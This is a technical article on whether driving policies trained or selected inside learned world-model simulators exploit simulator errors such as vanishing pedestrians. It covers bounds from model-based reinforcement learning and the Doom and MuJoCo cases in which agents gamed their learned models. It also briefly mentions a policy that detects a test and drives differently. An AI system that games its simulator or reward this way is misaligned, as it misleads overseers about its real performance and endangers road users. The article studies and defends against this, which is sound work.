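# Do Driving Policies Exploit Flaws in Learned World-Model Simulators?

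## How a learned driving simulator works, and what counts as exploiting it

A driving policy is the neural network in a self-driving car that turns sensor input into a planned path, or into steering and acceleration commands. Developers cannot try every version of a policy on public roads, because real driving is slow and expensive and a mistake can kill someone, so they run policies in simulators. Some of these simulators are now driving world models, which are neural networks that learn from recorded driving how a street scene changes as the car moves. A driving world model used in place of real roads for testing or training is a learned simulator. Learned simulators make mistakes, and a policy that developers improve inside one may come to benefit from those mistakes, scoring better in the simulator while driving no better, or worse, on the road.

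*AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "optimistic bias" for a world model's tendency to predict a safe outcome for an unsafe manoeuvre. In its hypothetical example, a policy proposes a path straight at a pedestrian. The world model has learned only from safe driving, so it generates a future in which the pedestrian has vanished instead of one with a collision. The reward function finds no collision in that future, and the plan scores well. The paper's picture shows a different case, in which a strip of greenery disappears from the middle of the road when the command sends the car off the road.

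Road users can vanish in a learned simulator. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested Vista, a video world model, on dashcam images from just before real crashes. In one clip, a van crosses the car's path and the two collide, but in Vista's version the van disappears. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated the collision in only 9 of 100 accidents. It more often avoided the collision by having the simulated car slow or leave the path the researchers had commanded than by making a road user vanish.

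### One step of the loop

The world model starts with a few past frames of camera video. The policy takes these frames as input and outputs a movement command, such as a speed and a curvature. The world model then uses the frames and the command to generate the next frame, which is meant to show what the cameras would have recorded if the car had moved that way. The policy uses the generated frame to choose its next command, and the process repeats. This is called a closed loop because the policy's actions change what it sees next. In an open loop, a recorded video plays regardless of the policy's commands. A rollout is one run of a policy through a simulator.

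In symbols, with $o$ for observations and $a$ for actions, the world model supplies

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}),$$

a probability distribution over the next observation, given everything seen and done so far. It has to be a distribution because the same history and the same command can lead to different futures (the pedestrian may stop at the kerb or step off it), and the simulator draws one of them. If the policy picks its action with probability $\pi(a_t \mid o_{1:t})$, then a rollout of $T$ steps from a given first observation has probability

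$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid o_{1:t})\; p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}).$$

On a real road, the first factor stays the same and the real world replaces the second. A simulated score can therefore be misleading wherever the learned $p_\theta$ differs from the real distribution along the paths this policy takes. Accuracy on the paths human drivers took is a weaker guarantee than accuracy on the policy's own paths.

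Practical systems differ in what the policy and the simulator exchange. In the training set-up of *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the policy outputs a whole planned trajectory, a tracking module and a vehicle dynamics model estimate where the car would end up, and the policy receives the next state and a reward. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines world models broadly enough to cover this set-up, because it allows the model to predict rewards as well as states and doesn't require the state to be an image.

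### How the next frame comes about

Raw video is too large to predict pixel by pixel, so most video world models compress it first. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the British company Wayve that compresses 24 frames from one camera, about 31 million numbers, into a grid of about 81,000 numbers. One network compresses and restores the video, and a second, larger network predicts how the compressed version, called the latent state, continues.

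There are two common ways to make that prediction. One is to generate tokens one after another, as language models do. Wayve's earlier model, *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023), works this way. It represents each frame as 576 tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary. A network predicts each token from the earlier frames, the tokens already produced for the current frame, any text prompt and the car's past actions. A separate decoder then turns the tokens into smooth video.

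GAIA-2 uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion. In training, the developers blend a real latent state $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $\tau x + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real latent state), and the network learns to predict $x - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the data. To generate a new latent state, the network starts from pure noise and takes 50 small steps in the directions it predicts, given the past frames and the commanded speed and curvature.

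Both models then use their own output as input. GAIA-2 predicts a short stretch of video, appends it to the context, slides the window forward and predicts again. Once a pedestrian is missing from the generated frames and the last real frames have left the window, nothing in the model's input shows that she was there.

The training objective does little to prevent such an error. It rewards matching recorded video, which almost never contains collisions, and it usually weights every part of the image equally. The Wisconsin researchers point out that background and general appearance then dominate the objective, while the events that matter for safety often fill a small part of the image, so a model can score well in training and still simulate pedestrians badly.

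### Hand-built, reconstructed and learned simulators

Older simulators, such as the widely used CARLA and MetaDrive, are hand-built and contain no learned video. Programmers write the rules of motion, and a graphics engine draws what the sensors would record. CARLA also underlies Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 test routes that *SparseDriveV2* (2026) uses for evaluation. One well-known weakness of these simulators is that rendered images differ from real camera images. Another, which Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, is that the surrounding cars in CARLA and similar tools typically obey simple rules or replay recorded paths.

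A reconstruction simulator builds a three-dimensional copy of a real street from a recording and renders it from the simulated car's current position. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in such copies, which they made with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as a cloud of small translucent blobs. Each copy looks like the street that was filmed, but it is limited to that street.

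Learned simulators generate the future instead of rendering a stored scene, and they differ in what they generate. GAIA-2 and Vista produce video. The world model in *AD-R1* produces occupancy grids, which divide the space around the car into cubes 40 centimetres wide and label what fills each one. It predicts the next three seconds from the previous two. Latent models predict compact internal states instead of images, and Think2Drive trains its planner on these states. Its world model learned from CARLA, so it reproduces CARLA's differences from reality and adds errors of its own.

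Learned simulators are attractive because they could show what would have happened if the car had done something else. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) recounts that the developers of Vista and of Drive-WM, another video model, present clips of abnormal or alternative manoeuvres as evidence of this ability. But a recording shows only the manoeuvre the driver chose, so nobody can check predictions about other manoeuvres against it. Russell and colleagues show a GAIA-2 clip in which the car veers into oncoming traffic and the oncoming vehicle swerves out of the way. A real driver might or might not have managed to do the same.

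### Testing, choosing and training

How much harm such errors do depends on how developers use the simulator. Testing a finished policy is least likely to exploit them. An error can make the policy's score too high or too low, but because the policy stays fixed, nothing steers it towards situations where the error raises its score, unless developers then revise the policy until the score improves.

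Errors in a simulator matter more when it is used to choose between options, because the option with the highest score wins, and an option can win through an error in its favour. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them benefits. The Wisconsin group tested this kind of selection on a small scale with a research van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart. At each decision point, the world model generated one future in which the van kept moving and one in which it braked, and a reward function picked the better one. Once the dummy had begun to cross, selection based on Vista's videos favoured braking in only 30% of cases. In one example, the dummy stayed at the same distance from the van. With the group's own model, which had also been trained on accident videos, the same reward function favoured braking every time. The choices were made on recorded images from six trials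 and the van never acted on them, but the error could decide the outcome without any policy having to learn anything.

Simulator errors matter most in training, because the simulator's feedback changes the policy over many rounds. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the general rule that the deeper the feedback reaches into an agent, the more harm a mistake does. Wang and colleagues add that a model used to train a policy cannot be used alone to certify it, because the policy has been optimised against the same errors that the test would need to detect.

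Much depends, too, on the kind of training, and *AD-R1* is a convenient place to see the difference because its objective combines two kinds. In the reinforcement-learning part, the policy samples a group of $G$ candidate paths (64 in one configuration), the world model predicts a future for each, and a reward function gives each future a score $r_i$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \log \pi(\text{path}_i \mid o), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

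The update makes paths that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Suppose one path runs through the spot where the pedestrian used to be. It incurs no collision penalty and earns the reward for progress that the braking paths give up, so the update can raise its probability relative to theirs.

The other part is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation. It adds the loss $-\log \pi(\text{path}_{\text{ref}} \mid o)$, which makes a reference path more probable whatever the simulator predicts. In *AD-R1*, that path comes from the policy as it stood before this training. This loss doesn't use simulated reward, so the policy gains nothing from the vanished pedestrian here. But when imitation takes place inside a learned simulator, the generated frames may contain a cue that reveals the target action, and the policy can lower its loss by relying on that cue instead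 of the road. This is shortcut learning, and the policy's gain from it is the lower imitation loss.

Developers accept the risks of reward maximisation because imitation has limits. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) says reinforcement learning can refine a policy towards long-run goals such as safety margins, which are hard to write into labelled examples. The survey adds that this requires high-fidelity environments and limits on exploration.

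### Three signs of exploitation

Simulator exploitation is behaviour that training or selection favours because a simulator error rewards it, and that brings no matching gain in reality. Let $J_{\text{sim}}$ be a policy's score in the simulator and $J_{\text{real}}$ its score on the same measure in real driving. When training turns policy $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$, three signs together identify exploitation:

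- The simulated score rises: $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_1) > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_0)$.
- The real score does not rise with it: $J_{\text{real}}(\pi_1) \le J_{\text{real}}(\pi_0)$.
- The gain disappears once somebody corrects the error: in the repaired simulator, $\pi_1$ no longer beats $\pi_0$.

For selection, $\pi_1$ is the winner and $\pi_0$ is the option it displaced. Wang and colleagues describe model exploitation as behaviour that improves inside the model and degrades on the real system, which is a stricter form of the first two conditions. The repair test is there because a simulated gain can fail to carry over for reasons unrelated to the simulator's errors, such as a badly designed reward. If the reward overvalues speed, a policy will speed even in a flawless simulator, so restoring the pedestrians will not correct the behaviour.

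Overfitting is also different from exploiting the simulator. An overfitted policy has adapted to the particular scenes it trained on, and it would do badly in new ones even if every generated frame were perfect. Testing in new scenes in the same simulator helps tell the two apart. The overfitted policy loses its advantage there, while a policy that relies on vanishing pedestrians keeps its advantage as long as pedestrians still vanish.

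Finding that a simulator makes errors is a much weaker result than finding that a policy exploits them. Vista's missing van is an error even if no policy gains from it, and a simulator can make thousands of mistakes that no policy learns to use.

A policy can exploit a simulator without recognising that it is in one. The update in *AD-R1* raises the probability of whatever scored above average, whether or not the network distinguishes generated frames from real ones. A policy that detected a test and drove differently in it would be a separate problem.

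### NAVSIM, a stand-in for the road

The real score is the expensive part of this definition, and academic groups seldom have it. Many report results on NAVSIM instead, a benchmark that a group from the University of Tübingen, NVIDIA and other institutions introduced in *NAVSIM* (2024). The policy receives real sensor data from a recorded drive and plans a path for the next four seconds. It gets no second look. A simple controller and vehicle model carry out the plan on a schematic map seen from above, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the PDM score, or PDMS:

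$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC stands for no collisions and DAC for staying on the drivable area. These two multiply the rest, so an at-fault collision with another road user or leaving the drivable area makes the scene's score zero. EP measures progress, TTC the time margin before a possible collision, and C comfort. Papers usually report the average over all scenes as a percentage. On NAVSIM's scenes, which were deliberately selected to be difficult, human drivers score 95 and a car that holds its speed and heading scores 22.

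Yan and colleagues' NAVSIM results are not closed-loop in the sense used here, although they are labeled that way, because the policy's actions do not change what it sees. *S2Planner* (2026) more carefully describes the score as judging one proposed path against a fixed future, not measuring long drives among traffic that reacts. A later version, NAVSIM v2, adds a second stage with follow-up views from other positions, but these are synthetic images generated in advance (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026). NAVSIM is therefore also a simulated measure, but it is a useful check on a learned simulator because its errors have a different origin. For example, recorded pedestrians do not vanish from NAVSIM when a path runs through them. A policy that improves in a world model but gets worse on NAVSIM has probably learned something false, though its performance on real streets remains unmeasured.

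## Theory: why optimising a policy against a learned simulator finds its errors

Model-based reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn reward inside a learned model of its environment. Researchers have worked out how far a policy's score in the learned model can differ from its real score, and why searching for high scores tends to find cases where the two differ. The mathematics applies to any learned simulator, including a driving world model.

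### How small errors add up

Suppose a rollout lasts $H$ steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of those rewards, so it lies between 0 and $H$. Let the state $s$ be everything the policy has observed so far. After action $a$, the next state has distribution $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ on the real road and $\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ in the simulator. Theorists usually measure the gap between the two by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event $A$:

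$$D_{\text{TV}}(P, \hat P) = \max_A \, |P(A) - \hat P(A)|.$$

If this distance is at most $e = 0.01$, an event with a 3% chance on the real road has a 2% to 4% chance in the simulator.

To see what this does to the return, take a real drive and swap its real transitions for simulated ones, one at a time, working backwards from the end. Swapping the transition after step $h$ (counting from 0) changes nothing before it. It can affect only the $H-1-h$ rewards still to come, which add up to at most $H-1-h$. In the worst case, the swap moves a share $e$ of the probability from the worst continuation to the best one, and the expected return changes by $e(H-1-h)$. Adding up all the swaps gives

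$$|J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}| \;\le\; \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} e\,(H-1-h) \;=\; e\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

Ten seconds of driving at 5 frames a second is 50 steps. With $e = 0.01$, the simulated return can be wrong by up to $0.01 \times 50 \times 49 / 2 = 12.25$, out of a maximum return of 50. Over 20 seconds, the limit rises to 49.5 out of 100. This limit grows roughly with the square of the drive's length, so its share of the maximum return grows roughly in proportion to the length.

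Results of this kind go by the name of the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard version overstates the damage somewhat, because it lets the same probability go astray more than once. Their corrected limit, for a simulator with the right reward function, is

$$H - \frac{1-(1-e)^H}{e},$$

which comes to about 10.5 in the 50-step example. A simple case reaches this limit exactly. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step until it crashes and 0 afterwards. On the real road it has a 1% chance of crashing at each step, but in the simulator it never crashes. Its simulated return is 50 and its real return is about 39.5. So the worst case allowed by the mathematics is a simulator that leaves out crashes, which is the optimistic bias that *AD-R1* describes.

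*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that sharper analysis will not shrink this gap much further, and that improvement has to come from changing what the simulator learns to predict accurately.

In practice, nobody knows $e$ for a video model. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that total variation is hard to estimate or minimise directly, so developers commonly minimise the distance between the predicted and recorded next states instead. The two measures can differ greatly. Deleting a distant pedestrian changes few pixels, so the distance stays small. But if the real next frame always contains her and the simulated one never does, the total variation is 1, its maximum. The paper suggests that learned models' bad reputation for compounding errors is due more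 to this mismatch than to errors accumulating over time.

### Accuracy on human driving is not enough

For the bound to hold, $e$ has to be small in the states that the new policy reaches. Developers usually measure a world model's error on held-out recordings of human driving, which contain the states that human drivers reached. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that averages the error over the states and actions that the policy itself visits inside the model.

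Suppose $e$ is 0.001 in ordinary driving and 0.2 when the car drifts towards the kerb. For a policy that never drifts, the limit over 50 steps is about 1.2. A second policy drifts towards the kerb in one step in twenty, spread evenly over the rollout, so its average error is about 0.011 and its limit is about 13.4. Testing the simulator on careful human driving would give an error of 0.001 in both cases.

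Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, split the problem into two measurable parts. One is $\epsilon_m$, the model's error on the states of the policy that collected the data. The other is $\epsilon_\pi$, the largest total variation distance between the actions of that policy and the new one. Their bound uses a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count only $\gamma^t$ as much, so that $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of the rollout. With rewards of at most $r_{\max}$,

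$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

If $\gamma = 0.98$ (corresponding to 50 steps), the maximum reward is 1 and both errors are 0.01, the bracket comes to 149. The return cannot exceed 50, so the formula guarantees nothing in this case. It is very pessimistic because it assumes nothing about how well the model generalises. In tests on simulated robots, Janner and colleagues found that the model's error rose as the policy moved away from the model's training data, but more slowly when the model was trained on more data.

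### Why the winning plan looks better than it is

So far the policy has been fixed. Training instead picks the policy that does best in the simulator, and that adds a problem of its own. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy on the real road and $\hat\pi$ the best one in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \le \big[J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)\big].$$

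The first bracket is how much the simulator underrates the best policy, and the second is how much it overrates the selected policy. Each can be as large as the error for a single policy, so the loss can be twice that error.

The second bracket tends to be positive even when the simulator's scores are not too high on average. Suppose a planner compares 64 candidate paths, the group size in one *AD-R1* configuration, and all 64 would do equally well on the road. The simulator adds an independent error to each score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The planner picks the path with the highest score, and the highest of 64 such errors averages about $2.3s$, so the chosen path looks about $2.3s$ better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for people who rank alternatives by their estimated value.

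Searching more candidates widens the gap. The winner's score is too high by about $3.2s$ with 1,000 candidates and about $4.9s$ with a million. For $n$ candidates the average excess stays below $s\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, so it grows slowly, but in this example none of the apparent improvement is real. The example is the least favourable case. When the candidates' true values differ, the highest score partly reflects a better path, and Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their paper that the excess shrinks as the true values move further apart. Similar paths also tend to share errors. An error that raises every score equally does not change the winner, so 64 similar paths may behave like far fewer independent ones.

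Reinforcement learning repeats this selection at every update. If the paths in a group are equally good, all the spread in their scores is simulator error. The *AD-R1* update divides by that spread, so even a tiny error produces a full-sized update. Errors that vary at random between rollouts largely cancel over many updates, because they favour a different path each time. But an error that recurs in the same situation pushes the policy in the same direction every time, and averaging over more rollouts will not remove it.

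The average size of a simulator's errors is a poor predictor of the harm they cause. One simulator might overrate every path by 0.1, while another overrates one path in 100 by 10 and scores the rest correctly. Both have an average error of 0.1, but the first always ranks the paths correctly. With the second, and 64 equally good candidates, there is a 47% chance that at least one path is overrated, in which case an overrated path will be chosen. With 500 candidates the chance is over 99%. A vanishing pedestrian is an error of this second kind, because it makes no difference to most paths and removes the whole collision penalty from a few.

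Bayesian statistics can partly correct for this by pulling every score towards a prior expectation, and noisier scores more strongly. If all the scores are equally noisy, the estimate of the winner's value becomes more realistic, but the same path still ranks first. The correction can change the winner only if some scores are less reliable than others and the developer can tell which.

### Penalising uncertainty

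Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, put that idea into the reward. Their setting resembles that of a driving developer with a store of recordings, because the policy has to learn from a fixed dataset without trying anything out in reality. They replace the reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error for that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the price of uncertainty. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model can't exceed its real return. A policy may still enter unfamiliar territory, but only if the expected reward is worth the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that the trained policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

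$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \big\{ J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi) \big\},$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ along the path that $\pi$ takes in the model. The policy that collected the data has a small $\epsilon_u$, so the trained policy should do at least nearly as well as that one.

This guarantee requires a large penalty. For rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.98$, the theoretical value of $\lambda$ is $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 49$. A model error of 0.01 then lowers the reward for a step by 0.49, about half the maximum, and a policy trained with this penalty would rarely leave familiar situations. Yu and colleagues instead tune $\lambda$ as a hyperparameter.

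They also have no $u$ that is certain to cover the true error. Instead, they train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task separately, and use the largest standard deviation that any member predicts for the next state. They acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes later versions of the method that use other estimates from the ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) still uses this approach, penalising epistemic uncertainty when training policies for real robots.

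In the MOPO experiments on simulated robots, training with the penalty gave a higher average score than the same kind of training without it in 11 of 12 tasks. The exception was a task with a one-legged hopping robot, where the data mixed expert and weaker demonstrations. On a scale where 100 is expert level, the penalised policy scored 23.7, the unpenalised policy 56.0, and plain imitation of the data 111.9.

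### Ending a rollout where the model is unreliable

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a hard line instead. A detector $U$ labels each combination of state and action "known" if the model's total variation error there is certain to be at most a chosen limit $\alpha$, and "unknown" otherwise. Known combinations follow the learned model as usual. An unknown one sends the rollout to an extra state named HALT, where it stays and earns $-\kappa$ at every step:

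$$\hat P_p(\cdot \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{HALT} & \text{if } U(s,a) = \text{unknown or } s = \text{HALT} \\ \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the penalty is as large as the largest possible reward $R_{\max}$ and the simulator's starting states follow the same distribution as the real environment's, a policy's return in this altered model exceeds its real return by at most $2\gamma R_{\max}\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. False rewards in unknown regions can no longer raise the simulated return, because the rollout ends before the policy collects them.

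Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty, which lets a policy pass briefly through an uncertain region and return to a familiar one. Both methods have a drawback in driving emergencies. If another car cuts in and every available manoeuvre leads to situations that are rare in the recordings, the detector halts every rollout, and the policy never learns which manoeuvre would have been best. A penalty has the same weakness if it is equally large for every manoeuvre. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from a fixed dataset can compensate when the data don't cover the situations the best policy would visit.

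### When the whole ensemble makes the same mistake

The definition of "known" in MOReL requires a guarantee that developers can't obtain for a large neural network. The practical version trains four models from different random starting weights and compares their predictions $f_i(s,a)$:

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert.$$

If this disagreement stays below a threshold, the detector labels the combination "known".

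Disagreement is a reasonable warning sign when the models have little data and each one fills the gap differently. It gives no warning of a mistake that they share. Write each prediction as

$$f_i = f_{\text{true}} + b + d_i,$$

where $b$ is the error common to all members and $d_i$ is what member $i$ adds. When the detector subtracts one prediction from another, $b$ cancels and only $d_i - d_j$ remains. A larger ensemble gives a better measure of the spread and still reveals nothing about $b$.

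Crashes are a likely source of such a shared error. Every member learns from the same recordings, in which a pedestrian in front of the car almost always ends up safe because the driver braked or she stepped back. All the members may then predict a safe outcome for a car that keeps going. In that case the MOPO penalty would be close to zero and the MOReL detector would not stop the rollout, so the policy would receive the full false reward. How often this happens in driving has to be measured. A developer can look for it by testing the models on real or staged accidents. The Wisconsin group's experiment with the research van suggests that including accident videos in the training data can reduce the underlying error.

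### Short rollouts from real states

Another defence is to keep rollouts short, so that the model's errors have less time to build up. In MBPO (Janner et al.), each rollout starts from a state recorded in the real environment and runs for only $k$ steps in the model. With $e = 0.01$, the error over a rollout of 5 steps, or one second at 5 frames a second, is at most 0.1 out of 5, or 2%, compared with 24.5% for ten seconds. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the common choice of fewer than ten steps to this growth in error.

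The matching guarantee simplifies to a bound with two terms that pull in opposite directions:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{branch}}(\pi) - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_{m'}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error on the new policy's states, and $J_{\text{branch}}$ is the return when an older policy drives up to the branching point. The first term in the brackets accounts for relying on the older policy and shrinks as $k$ grows. The second accounts for accumulated model error and rises with $k$. If only the error on the older policy's states is available, the bound is so pessimistic that its best value is at $k=0$, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues justify short rollouts by adding a measured estimate of how well the model generalises.

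A one-second rollout often ends before a bad decision, such as speeding towards a junction, has had its consequences. The policy therefore needs a separate value function, a network that estimates the reward after the rollout ends, and this may also be too optimistic if its data contain no crashes. Starting rollouts from recorded human driving also gives the policy little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. MBPO avoids this by repeatedly collecting new data with the latest policy, which for a car would mean putting half-trained policies on the road.

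Short rollouts also don't prevent errors in the first few frames. Vista usually missed real collisions that were only half a second away, so even a one-second horizon would have been too long. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of each rollout to the model's uncertainty, which helps only if the uncertainty estimate detects the error.

### Staying close to a reference policy

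A developer can also limit how far the policy moves from one that already drives acceptably, such as a policy trained to imitate people. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where $U$ is the simulated reward, $\pi_0$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the strength of the constraint. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ grows as the new policy gives high probability to actions that the reference policy rarely takes. This keeps the car near situations that the world model learned from. It also keeps the policy near the reference policy's faults, and a strong constraint blocks real improvements along with false ones.

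For a single choice between paths, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{U(a)/\beta}.$$

The reward is in the exponent, so the constraint limits the effect of small errors much better than that of large ones. With $\beta = 0.2$, an error that adds 0.1 to a rare path's score multiplies the path's probability by about 1.6, while an error that adds 1 multiplies it by almost 150. If the reference policy would drive through the pedestrian's position once in 10,000 attempts, the larger error would raise that to about once in 70.

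Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the extreme version of this problem, mainly in language models. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With such errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high measured reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and achieving no more real value than it does. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, letting the policy move further from the reference does bring real gains. A reward with an upper limit, such as PDMS, rules out arbitrarily high measured rewards, but the once-in-70 example can still occur because it needs an error of only one point.

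Kwa and colleagues also cite research showing that constraining a policy's actions can fail to control where those actions lead. For example, steering with an extra curvature of 0.002 per metre adds only a very gentle bend, but at 15 metres per second it moves the car about 5.6 metres sideways in 5 seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. Constraining the states the policy visits is better suited to this problem.

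### An error must be within reach, and it must pay

The bounds describe the worst simulator compatible with a given $e$, one in which every error falls where it changes the return most and all the errors push the return in the same direction. Real errors need not do either. A parked car of the wrong colour usually leaves the reward unchanged, and an error that makes a dangerous path look worse steers training away from it. In their MBPO experiments, Janner and colleagues found that returns in the model tended to be lower than real returns, and that a policy trained on short enough rollouts may not exploit the model at all.

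A policy can learn to exploit a simulator error, however large, only if its own actions reach the error during training and the error makes that path score higher than the alternatives. A low initial probability of reaching the error is weak protection, because training gives the policy so many attempts. If the policy takes a faulty path once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 64 attempts has only a 0.6% chance of including that path, but 1,000 such groups have a 99.8% chance of including it at least once.

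Whether a policy exploits an error also depends on whether it can represent the behaviour required, and a small network may be unable to distinguish the exact circumstances in which the error occurs. But none of these formulas includes the size of the policy network, so they don't support the claim that a policy smaller than its simulator will not exploit the simulator's errors.

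## Experiments in games and robotics

In theory, training can produce a policy that exploits a simulator's errors. Several groups working outside driving have tested this by scoring a policy both in the learned model and in the environment that the model imitates. In the older experiments, that environment is a video game or a physics simulator, so a policy can fail without causing harm.

### The Doom agent

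Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to survive in a room of the video game Doom, where monsters on the far side throw fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent stays alive, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 games played at random, then trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and a second to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent dies. The agent trained entirely inside the second network's predictions. An evolutionary algorithm tested many versions of the agent and favoured those that survived longest.

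In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move so that it vanished. This doesn't work in the real game, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case as an agent exploiting a flaw in its world model. The agent's controller had only 1,088 adjustable weights, while the network it exploited had about 1.7 million, so a policy can exploit a simulator more than a thousand times its size.

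This controller had an unusual advantage because its input included the predicting network's hidden state. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. A driving policy that receives only generated camera images has no such access, but a planner that trains on a world model's internal states, as in Think2Drive, has similar access.

To make such tricks harder to find, Ha and Schmidhuber changed the sampling temperature. The network assigns a probability to each of several possible next states (a monster fires, or it doesn't), and the simulator draws one. At a temperature near 0, it almost always draws the most likely one. At 1 it follows the learned probabilities, and above 1 it draws unlikely outcomes more often than the network predicts. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and ran each agent 100 times in the real game. The table gives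 average scores and the spread between runs.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost perfectly in the model and slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 0.10, the simulator never sampled the outcome in which a monster fires, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would therefore have scored about 2,100, so training could not select for better ones, which explains the gap without exploitation. The vanishing fireballs are the real case of exploitation, but the paper doesn't give separate scores for those agents.

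Added randomness probably helped for two reasons. The monsters fired, so the agent had to learn to dodge, and a trick that depends on an exact response from the network works less often when the response varies. But the randomness also made the simulated game harder and less realistic. Fireballs moved unpredictably, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.30, the score in the real game fell back to 753.

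Across the first four temperatures, the real score rose as the simulated score fell, so a developer who chose the temperature by simulated score would have picked the worst agent. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing agents in the real game, and the equivalent for a car is a road test.

### Ensembles in simulated robots

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) worked with six simulated robots that swim, hop, run or walk. They used a physics simulator, MuJoCo, as the real environment. In each round, they ran the current policy in MuJoCo to collect 3,000 time steps of experience (6,000 for the humanoid robot), retrained their model on all the data so far, and then improved the policy inside the model.

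When the swimming robot's policy was trained with a single model, its predicted return rose during a round of training while its real return fell, which are the first two signs of exploitation. Kurutach and colleagues explain that training steers the policy towards states it has rarely visited, where the model makes errors in the policy's favour.

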